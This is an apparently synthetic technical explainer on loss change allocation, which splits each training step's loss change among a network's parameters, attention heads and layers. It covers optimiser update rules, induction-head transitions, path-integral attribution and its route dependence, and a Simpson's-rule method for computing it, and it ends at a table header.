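# Loss change allocation across layers and attention heads during training

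## What a training step changes in a transformer

Loss change allocation is a method for studying how a neural network learns. A network's loss is a number that measures how bad its predictions are, and training consists of many small adjustments that, on the whole, lower it. The method divides the change in loss from one adjustment among the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A parameter's share is negative if its movement lowered the loss and positive if its movement raised it. Apart from numerical error, the shares add up to the total change. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *LCA* and tested it on small image classifiers. Later researchers applied it to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

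### From the loss to the update

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of the algorithms that train such models, writes the loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the sequences in the data. Researchers usually report the average loss per token in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, while one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

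The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is a slope. If a parameter's entry is 2, raising that parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Training therefore moves each parameter against its slope. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost far too much, so the training program draws a small random sample, the minibatch, and computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on that sample alone. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, is then

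$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. "Small" is relative. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which trains language models of 30 to 600 million parameters, a minibatch is 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about a million tokens in all.

Momentum gives the update a memory. The optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter movements) keeps a running total of past gradients, lets it fade by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and moves along the total:

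$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, v_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a common choice, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight, so the parameters can keep moving in a direction that no longer lowers the loss on the current minibatch.

Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The first moment $m_t$ averages the gradients. The second moment, which now takes over the letter $v_t$, averages their squares:

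$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Adam's running averages of the gradient, $m_t$, and of its square, $v_t$, start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The parameter then changes by $-\eta\, \hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With Kingma and Ba's default of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in $m_t$.

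Because of this division, multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by a hundred leaves its movement unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, since the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. On the first step, every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by almost exactly $\eta$, however steep its slope. The distance a parameter moves under Adam is therefore a poor guide to how much it changed the loss, because a parameter with a tiny gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient.

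AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero. Ranganath gives the usual modern form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

An older practice was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss and pass its gradient through the optimiser. For plain stochastic gradient descent, this is equivalent to weight decay once $\lambda$ is rescaled. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence fails under Adam because dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ also shrinks the penalty, so parameters with a history of large gradients barely decay. They instead applied the decay separately, outside the division. Their original formula multiplies $\lambda$ by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, so values of $\lambda$ do not carry over from one convention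 to the other. In the form above, $\lambda = 0.1$ with $\eta = 0.001$ shrinks each weight by one part in ten thousand per step; in the original form, $\lambda = 0.1$ at full schedule would shrink it by a tenth. Both forms compute the decay without using the data, so it can either raise or lower the loss.

### Which loss fell?

The gradient comes from a minibatch, but researchers usually want to know about the loss on the whole training set, or on text the model never trained on. These losses are different functions of the same parameters. A minibatch gradient points the right way on average, but as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes, a single step can fail to go downhill on the full training loss. The paper's illustration has one parameter, and each training example's loss is a parabola, with the minima spread evenly between −1 and 1. When the parameter is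 far to the left of the minima, every example pushes it to the right. Once it is among them, different examples push it in different directions, and a step computed from one example may move it away from 0, the best overall value.

A training log typically records the loss on one minibatch and then, after the update, the loss on the next. The difference between the two entries therefore mixes the effect of the update with random variation between minibatches. Measuring the first minibatch again after the update would overstate the improvement, because the optimiser fitted the update to that sample. To measure the effect of a step, one has to compute the loss before and after it on a fixed set of data that includes more than the minibatch. The loss on this set is called the evaluation loss.

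Lan and colleagues measured loss changes on the whole training set because they wanted to study training itself, separately from whether the network was memorising or learning something general. Loss on a held-out set, which the optimiser never touches, also depends on how well the network generalises. Over many passes through the same data, the training loss can keep falling while the held-out loss rises. The gap tends to be smaller for a language model that sees each text only once, but anyone who splits a loss change still has to state which set they used.

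Curvature, like noise, can make a step raise the loss. A gradient, even one computed on all the data, gives the slope only at the starting point, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every pair of parameters, and it describes the curvature in every direction. On the one-parameter loss $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, whose curvature is $S$, gradient descent gives $x_{t+1} = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$, so when $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$ each step crosses the minimum and ends at a higher loss on the other side.

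Neural networks reach that threshold during training. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gradients computed on the full data, which removes minibatch noise. The largest curvature rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The parameters bounced back and forth along the steepest directions, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run.

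### The parameter groups

The updates above treat $\theta$ as one long list. In a transformer, the entries of that list fall into groups with quite different functions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these groups in a notation that is now common. The network holds one vector for each token position, and every component works from that vector and adds its output back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

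An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head uses four matrices to move information between positions. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position into a key. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. $W_V$ extracts a value from each of those positions, and $W_O$ writes the weighted sum of the values back into the residual stream.

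The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so it is reasonable to treat each head as a unit. For speed, software usually stores the weights of all the heads in a layer in a few large matrices, so an analyst who wants to study one head has to extract that head's blocks from them.

An MLP block acts on each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Normalisation rescales the vector before each block, usually with a small set of learned multipliers. The output matrix, or unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

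*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mostly uses a GPT-2 model with about 50 million parameters, two layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Assuming GPT-2's usual proportions, the parameters are divided unevenly, roughly as follows.

| Group | Matrices | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, which GPT-2 reuses as its output matrix | 768 × 50,257 | 38.6 million |
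| One attention head | $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ (96 × 768 each) and $W_O$ (768 × 96) | 295,000 |
| All sixteen heads | as above | 4.7 million |
| One MLP block | 3,072 × 768 and 768 × 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| All normalisation | multipliers and offsets, 768 of each per place | 8,000 |

Embeddings hold more than two thirds of this model's parameters, and a single attention head holds about half a per cent. In large models, the layers hold most of the parameters.

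Ranganath points out that the groups also differ in the typical size of their gradients and in their curvature. They can also follow different update rules. AdamW remains the dominant optimiser for large language models, but Muon is a serious rival. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole, while Adam treats each number in it separately. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. The Muon runs in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* use Muon only for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation, so each training step combines two algorithms.

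### A transition: the induction head

Training usually looks gradual. A transition is a short interval in which a capability, an internal structure or the loss changes much faster than before and after. Many papers call this a phase change or phase transition. The best-studied transition in language models is the formation of induction heads.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" several times and the tokeniser splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. It normally takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer marks each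 position with the token before it, and the induction head searches for a mark that matches the current token. Researchers score a head by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, then measuring how much the head attends, during the copy, to the token that came next the first time.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed induction heads through the training of dozens of transformers. They also tracked in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve predictions. They measured it as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In their models the gap was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and stayed there until training ended. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the ordinary loss curve showed a small bump.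 One-layer models, which lack the second layer that induction heads need, had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The shared timing is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, particularly for the large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved points across training. They also suggested another explanation, that the network may first learn to combine heads across layers at that moment, with induction heads as one of several results. Two interventions make a causal role more plausible. When the architecture was changed so that a single layer could perform induction, one-layer models gained in-context learning and the transition came earlier in deeper models. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed nearly all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is still mostly correlational.

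Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length (the number of tokens in a sequence) predict when induction heads appear during training. The predicted and observed points have a correlation of 0.986, and model size adds nothing significant to the prediction. Their formula puts the onset at about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and at about 400 million for batches of 512 such sequences. The published OLMo models include a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) every 1,000 steps, but the first comes about 4 billion tokens into training, probably after induction heads have appeared.

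A sudden drop in loss can come from gradual changes inside the network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label an image by comparing it with two labelled images, with the labels reshuffled every time. The loss plateaued while the model split its predictions between the two labels, then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. The researchers intervened on the network's internal values during training and traced the drop to three subcircuits, each of which had been improving smoothly.

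Induction behaviour was also spread across many heads, with every head in the second layer learning some of it. Deleting the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and deleting any other had almost no effect, yet the strongest head on its own reached 98% accuracy. Removing one head at a time would therefore have made it look as if almost no head was responsible.

The induction transition is unusual because it is visible on the loss curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt changes happen throughout training but disappear in the average loss, because many sharp drops at different times combine into a smooth curve. Even when a drop is visible, the curve gives only one number per step. Each step changes the embeddings, every attention head, every MLP block and the normalisation parameters together,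 so the curve alone cannot show which of them produced the drop.

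## How one step's loss change is split among parameters

Measuring the evaluation loss before and after a step gives only the total change. Finding each parameter's contribution is harder because all the parameters move at once and the effect of each movement depends on the others. Loss change allocation treats the step as a path from the old parameter values to the new ones and adds up how much each parameter's movement changes the loss along that path.

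### From a slope to a path integral

When each parameter $i$ has slope $g_i$ and moves by a tiny amount $\delta_i$, the effects on the loss add:

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one parameter, so the sum already splits the loss change among parameters. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019), a plain-language account of the method, uses the example of a step that lowers the loss from 1.85 to 1.84. The approximation divides this 0.01 among the parameters, which computing the difference directly would not do. A parameter that moves down its slope has a negative allocation and is helping. One that moves up its slope has a positive allocation and is hurting, and one that stays still or has zero slope has an allocation of zero.

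The approximation is good only while the slopes stay roughly constant. For larger movements the method relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus: the total change in a function equals the integral of its rate of change. Let $\theta(\alpha)$ be a route through parameter space, with $\alpha$ running from 0 at the old values to 1 at the new ones. Then

$$L(\theta(1)) - L(\theta(0)) = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\big(\theta(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\theta_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

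The sum is a path integral, and $A_i$ is the allocation to parameter $i$. A training step fixes only the two ends of the route. The usual choice is the straight segment between them, on which every parameter has covered the same fraction of its distance at any moment. With $\delta = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$, the allocation becomes

$$A_{t,i} = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t + \alpha\delta)\,d\alpha$$

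which is the parameter's movement times its average slope along the segment. The first-order estimate, $g_i\delta_i$, uses the slope at the start instead of the average.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the difference. Suppose the model's output is the product $ab$ and the target is 1, so that $L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The slopes are $b(ab-1)$ for $a$ and $a(ab-1)$ for $b$. One step moves the parameters from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.8), and the loss falls from 0.28125 to 0.02, a change of −0.26125. Both slopes are −0.375 at the start. The first-order estimate is therefore −0.1875 for $a$, which moved by 0.5, and −0.1125 for $b$, which moved by 0.3. These add up to −0.3, about 15% too much. On the straight segment $a = 0.5+0.5\alpha$ and $b = 0.5+0.3\alpha$, and the integrals are

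$$A_a = 0.5\int_0^1 \big(-0.375 - 0.025\alpha + 0.195\alpha^2 + 0.045\alpha^3\big)\,d\alpha = -0.155625$$

$$A_b = 0.3\int_0^1 \big(-0.375 - 0.175\alpha + 0.275\alpha^2 + 0.075\alpha^3\big)\,d\alpha = -0.105625$$

These add up to −0.26125 exactly. In a real network, the first-order estimate can have the wrong sign. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, integrated along the segments of individual updates to language models. For one update, the first-order estimate was a fall of 0.13 nats in the loss on an earlier task, but the loss rose by 0.29 nats. For a network the integral has no closed form, so researchers approximate it from gradients at a few points along the segment, which leaves a small numerical error.

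Allocations can be summed over steps as well as parameters, because each step starts where the last one ended. A run of $T$ steps with $K$ parameters gives a $T \times K$ table whose total is the final loss minus the initial loss. Summing one parameter's entries up to a given step gives its cumulative allocation. Summing a block of the table gives, for example, the loss change allocated to one layer between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

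The integral is also linear in the parameters' movement, so one can split that movement by source before multiplying by the slope. Ruscio and colleagues do this to separate the contribution of momentum from that of the current gradient. *ExPLAIND* (2025) derives a related exact decomposition of a model's predictions for AdamW, with a separate term for weight decay.

### From protecting parameters to observing training

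The per-parameter path integral entered deep learning as a way to stop networks from forgetting. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wanted to train a network on one task after another without erasing the earlier ones. During each task, every parameter keeps a running total $\omega_k$ of slope times movement, with the sign reversed so that lowering the loss counts as positive. When the task ends, the method computes

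$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the net distance the parameter moved and $\xi$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. During the next task $\Omega_k$ acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the parameter back to its old value. Dividing by the squared distance gives the spring's energy the same units as the loss. An earlier method, elastic weight consolidation, set the stiffness from a measurement at the final parameter values only, whereas Synaptic Intelligence uses the whole training path.

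To save computation, Synaptic Intelligence takes the slope from the same minibatch that produced the update. Zenke and colleagues warned that this would typically overestimate the contributions, and Benzing (2020) calculated the size of the overestimate in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*. Suppose one parameter's minibatch slope is $g+\sigma$, where $g$ is the true slope and $\sigma$ is noise that averages zero. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the parameter by $-(g+\sigma)$. The true slope times this movement averages $-g^2$, but the minibatch slope times the movement averages $-(g^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2])$, so the minibatch slope overestimates each parameter's contribution by the variance of its noise.

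Benzing then built two variants of the method. One takes the slope from an independent minibatch, which removes the bias. The other multiplies the movement by the difference between the two minibatch gradients, which is pure noise. On a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR images, the original method reached 74.4% accuracy, the unbiased variant 72.5%, and the noise-only variant 75.1%. Synaptic Intelligence works because of the bias rather than the path integral. A biased total can still help protect parameters, but anyone using it to observe learning would mistake gradient noise for progress.

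*Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Wiewel and Yang, 2019) used the integral to measure how much each parameter contributes to forgetting. Wiewel and Yang trained a small image classifier on a second task and split the change in its loss on the first task among the parameters. The loss they split therefore differed from the loss that drove the updates, and a positive allocation meant that a parameter contributed to forgetting. When the network learned handwritten digits two classes at a time, with one output layer for all ten, the last layers contributed most of the forgetting, while the weights of the second convolutional layer lowered the old task's loss on average. Wiewel and Yang checked their sums against the directly measured loss change and recommended adding intermediate points between updates when the two disagree.

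Lan and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary training on a single task. They computed the slopes on the whole training set, which avoids Benzing's bias, and recorded an allocation for every parameter at every step. They also kept negative and positive contributions separate, which let them look for the parts of a network that were raising the loss. Synaptic Intelligence does not keep them separate in practice, since Benzing could reproduce its published results only by setting a parameter's total to zero whenever that parameter had raised the loss overall.

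### The total is fixed, the split is not

The total is the loss at the end point minus the loss at the starting point, so it is the same for any smooth route between them. The amount allocated to each parameter can depend on the route. In the two-parameter example, one could move $a$ all the way first and then $b$, or $b$ first and then $a$.

| Route from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.8) | Allocation to $a$ | Allocation to $b$ | Total |
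|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | −0.155625 | −0.105625 | −0.26125 |
| $a$ first, then $b$ | −0.15625 | −0.105 | −0.26125 |
| $b$ first, then $a$ | −0.16 | −0.10125 | −0.26125 |

The last two rows correspond to experiments one could run. If only $a$ moves, the loss changes by −0.15625. If $b$ moves and $a$ stays frozen, the loss ends at 0.18 instead of 0.02, so moving $a$ as well changes the loss by −0.16. Both are reasonable measures of $a$'s effect, but neither kind of experiment splits the total loss change of −0.26125 between the parameters. The effects of moving each parameter alone add up to −0.2575, and the effects found by freezing each in turn add up to −0.265.

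The gap between two routes has a simple formula. Green's theorem, which turns an integral around a closed loop into one over the area inside, gives

$$A_a(b\text{ first}) - A_a(a\text{ first}) = \iint \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,da\,db$$

with the integral taken over the rectangle between the two routes. The mixed second derivative is the interaction between the parameters, the rate at which moving one changes the slope of the other. Here it equals $2ab-1$, which is −0.5 at the start of the step and +0.6 at the end. The negative and positive regions nearly cancel and leave −0.00375, so the routes agree closely in this example mostly by luck. On a step from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the loss falls from 0.5 to 0, whichever parameter moves first gets nothing and the other gets the entire −0.5, while the straight segment gives each of them half.

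The choice of route matters less when steps are small. Halving both parameters' movements halves the first-order terms but divides the area of the rectangle by four, and the amount that depends on the route shrinks by roughly the same factor. The route can still matter for a single small update in a large network, because an enormous number of parameter pairs interact and their effects need not cancel.

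Even within one update, the segment is a convention, since the optimiser jumps directly from one point to the next. Over many updates, the chain of segments follows the points that training visited, and a single straight line from the first point to the last would usually give a different split. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a line between a network trained to reproduce its input image and one trained to repair a particular kind of damage. It integrates at 50 points along the line and sums the results by filter and by layer to choose which filters to adapt. Because training did not follow this line, the results reflect how the two networks differ but cannot show which filters lowered the loss during training.

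### A straight segment halves each interaction

What the straight segment does with interactions is clearest for a step small enough that the second derivatives barely change. Let $H_{ij}$ be the entry of the Hessian for parameters $i$ and $j$. After a fraction $\alpha$ of the step, the slope for parameter $i$ is $g_i + \alpha\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$. Multiplying by $\delta_i$ and integrating over $\alpha$ gives

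$$A_i \approx g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

The first two terms involve parameter $i$ alone. The interaction between $i$ and $j$ changes the loss by $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$, which is split equally between $A_i$ and $A_j$ regardless of how far each parameter moved. Moving the parameters one at a time, with $i$ before $j$, would instead assign the whole interaction to $j$.

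Higher-order terms follow a similar rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrating along a straight path divides any product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If a term contains one movement to the hundredth power and another to the first, the split is 100 to 1. The two-parameter loss is a polynomial, so this rule reproduces its allocations exactly. The terms below use $u$ and $v$ for the movements of $a$ and $b$ (0.5 and 0.3).

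| Term in the loss change | Value | To $a$ | To $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.375u$ | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| $-0.375v$ | −0.1125 | 0 | −0.1125 |
| $0.125u^2$ | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0 |
| $0.125v^2$ | 0.01125 | 0 | 0.01125 |
| $-0.5uv$ | −0.075 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 |
| $0.5u^2v$ | 0.0375 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| $0.5uv^2$ | 0.0225 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| $0.5u^2v^2$ | 0.01125 | 0.005625 | 0.005625 |
| Sum | −0.26125 | −0.155625 | −0.105625 |

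The step is large, and stopping after the second-order terms would give a total of −0.3325, which is further from the true loss change than the first-order estimate. The second-order formula is useful for understanding how the method treats an interaction, but it is not reliable for computing an allocation over a step this large.

The same integral is used to explain a network's predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which divides a prediction among the pixels or words of the input. It integrates the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Replacing the pixels with parameters, the baseline with the old parameter values and the prediction with the loss gives the allocation for one step. An explanation of a prediction depends on which baseline the analyst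 picks, but no such choice is needed for a training step because its starting point is already fixed.

Both come from the economic problem of dividing the cost of a shared service among its users. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 solution follows a straight path from zero demand to the actual demand and charges each user for the average marginal cost along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extended the question to a change between any two points and allowed negative shares, which make little sense when dividing a bill but are necessary for loss change allocation. In one of its examples, a firm buys goods abroad. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the unit price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by its slope at the end point and adding the results would give a rise of 130.5.

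Another method, Shapley–Shubik, moves one variable at a time and averages over every order. In the two-parameter example, it assigns −0.158125 to $a$ and −0.103125 to $b$. Sun and Sundararajan proved that it agrees with the straight path only when the function is a sum of terms that are each either a function of a single variable or a product in which no variable has a power above one. The two-parameter loss contains $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, so the two methods differ. With $n$ parameters there are $n!$ orders, which rules out an exact calculation for any real network.

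Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which they call the choice between the straight path and averaging over orders somewhat subjective. Their function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are raised from zero to 1 and 3. The straight path gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one throughout, while averaging over orders gives each input half.

They did offer a mathematical case for the straight path, but later work had to correct it. They claimed that, among single-path methods, only the straight path gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found other paths with that property, though they saw no reason to use them. A broader claim, that only path methods meet a list of basic requirements such as adding up to the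 total, also needed correcting. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that averages over several paths also meet the requirements, and that theorems about cost sharing do not carry over automatically because cost shares are never negative.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored a uniqueness result by requiring that a method give the same answer when an input's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Among single paths on which no coordinate reverses direction, only the straight path meets this requirement and treats interchangeable inputs alike. That is a good reason to use it as the default, but it does not show that two interacting parameters each caused half of the resulting loss change.

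The split assumes that the slopes exist along the route. Many networks use functions with kinks, such as ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Crossing a kink doesn't affect the split, because a single point adds nothing to an integral. But if the route runs along a kink, the split is undefined. For example, max(x, y) has no well-defined slopes anywhere on the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This happens only if a training step lines up exactly with a kink.

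### What survives a change of coordinates

Different sets of parameters can describe the same network function, so an allocation may depend on the set chosen. Rescaling or shifting a single parameter does not affect the allocation. For example, recording $a$ in units half as large makes it move by 1 instead of 0.5 and halves every slope with respect to it, so each product of slope and movement stays the same.

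A group of parameters allows much more freedom. Suppose new coordinates $\phi$ describe the parameters of group $G$ and depend on nothing outside $G$. At each point of the route the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_k}\,d\phi_k = \sum_{i\in G}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,d\theta_i$$

so the group's total is the same in both descriptions, even though the individual allocations inside it may look completely different. An analyst can rotate the coordinates inside one attention head, for instance, without affecting the head's allocation.

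The invariance, however, holds only when the new coordinates describe the same path that training has already taken. A nonlinear change of coordinates, such as replacing a weight with its logarithm, turns the original straight segment into a curve, so a straight line in the new coordinates would be a different path. An optimiser such as Adam would also take different steps if it ran in rotated coordinates.

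Switching to coordinates that mix groups does change the allocation. Suppose we keep $a$ in the example but replace $b$ with the product $p = ab$. The loss is now $\tfrac12(p-1)^2$, which does not depend on $a$ when $p$ is fixed. The allocation to $a$ drops from −0.155625 to zero and $p$ receives the entire −0.26125, although $a$ takes the same values as before. This happens because moving $a$ on its own used to leave $b$ fixed, but now $b$ shrinks to keep the product constant.

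Sun and Sundararajan give a practical example of this problem. An advertiser pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites, and both prices double. The average price per click still falls, from about 50 cents to 4 cents, because the number of cheap clicks grows a hundredfold. Attributing the change in spending to the average price makes it seem that prices lowered spending, but adding up the attributions to the two separate prices correctly shows that they raised it. The average mixes prices with quantities, just as $p$ mixes $a$ with $b$.

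Allocating loss change to a head or layer means using coordinates in which the rest of the network's stored parameters are held fixed. Researchers can choose other coordinates. Kangaslahti and colleagues, for example, split the loss along directions that involve many parameters, which divides the same total differently.

### Sign and units

Lan and colleagues call their measure grounded because its parts are in units of loss and add up to an actual change in the loss. An allocation of −0.01 nats to a layer means the same in any network trained on a loss in nats, and one can compare it directly with the overall fall in loss. The distance a parameter moves has neither property. In the half-size units above, $a$ appears to move twice as far, even though the change to the model is the same.

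Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to choose which parameters to protect, has a similar weakness. For one parameter, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability the model assigns to a label drawn from its own predictions. It measures how sensitive those predictions are to the parameter at one point in training, whether or not the parameter moves. Lan and colleagues give the example of doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next. The network computes the same function, but the Fisher information of both layers changes, and so does the total.

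Squared slopes and distances are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a parameter's movement lowered or raised the loss. Suppose the two-parameter model moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25) instead. The product is 0.25 at both ends, so the loss does not change. Both parameters moved, and both had steep slopes at the start. Along the straight segment, the allocation is −0.137 to $a$ and +0.137 to $b$, which means that the movement in $a$ lowered the loss by exactly as much as the movement in $b$ raised it.

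## Computing the split accurately and at a feasible cost

The accuracy and cost of approximating the path integral from gradients depend on the number of points used along each segment, the amount of data used to compute each gradient, and the number of training steps covered.

### The calculation for one step

1. Save the current parameters, $\theta_t$. The gradient of the evaluation loss at this point, $g^{\text{start}}$, is already available from the previous step.
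2. Let the optimiser make its ordinary update from its minibatch. The difference between the new and old parameters is the movement $\delta$, which includes the effects of momentum and weight decay.
3. Set the parameters to the halfway point, $\theta_t + \tfrac12\delta$, and compute the gradient of the evaluation loss there, $g^{\text{mid}}$.
4. Set the parameters to $\theta_{t+1}$, compute $g^{\text{end}}$ and record the evaluation loss.
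5. For every parameter $i$, compute the allocation

$$A_{t,i} \approx \delta_i\,\frac{g_i^{\text{start}} + 4\,g_i^{\text{mid}} + g_i^{\text{end}}}{6}$$

6. Add up the allocations and compare the sum with the measured change in the evaluation loss. If they differ too much, compute gradients at more points.
7. Store the allocations, or only their sums over heads and layers, and continue training from $\theta_{t+1}$.

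The program computes all three gradients on the same evaluation set, which it processes in chunks. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during training, has to be off or fixed, because otherwise the three would be gradients of different functions. The optimiser never receives these extra gradients, so the measurement doesn't affect training.

The weights 1, 4 and 1 come from Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through the three slopes and takes its average height. The rule is exact if the slope along the segment is a polynomial of degree three or lower, as it is in the two-parameter example. On the step from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.8), the slope for $a$ is −0.375 at the start, −0.333125 halfway and −0.16 at the end. The weighted average is −0.31125, and multiplying it by the movement of 0.5 gives −0.155625, the exact allocation. The first-order estimate was −0.1875, and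 averaging only the two end slopes would give −0.13375.

Lan and colleagues call this the Runge–Kutta method, after a family of methods for solving differential equations. The fourth-order version reduces to Simpson's rule here because the slope depends only on position along the segment. They also tried the trapezoid, midpoint and Boole's rules, which use other points and weights, and found that Simpson's rule worked best for the same amount of computation.

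Simpson's rule takes only about twice as much computation as the first-order estimate, although it uses three gradients per step instead of one. Each step after the first starts where the previous one ended, so it reuses that gradient and needs only two new ones. Over 5,000 steps, that makes 10,001 gradients, compared with 5,000 for the first-order estimate.

When the sum is still too far from the measured loss change, Lan and colleagues halve the interval. They add gradients at one quarter and three quarters of the way and apply Simpson's rule to each half, so each step needs four new gradients. They keep halving until the step's error is below 0.001, and they also require the accumulated error at the end of training to be below 1%.

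The 1% requirement is necessary because an error of 0.001 is large for a single step. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with 273,066 parameters, Zhou and colleagues report an average allocation of $-2.4\times10^{-9}$ per parameter and step, so an average step lowers the loss by about 0.00066. Errors of 0.001 in the same direction at every step would add up to more than the total decrease in loss.

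Both tolerances apply to the total, where errors in individual allocations can cancel. Someone studying a single attention head should therefore also check that its allocation barely changes when they add more points.

### How far off the first-order estimate can be

Lan and colleagues compared the two methods on small classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The errors below are percentages of the actual loss change over all of training, averaged over three runs. A negative error means the allocations implied too low a final loss.

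| Network and optimiser | First-order error | Error with Simpson's rule |
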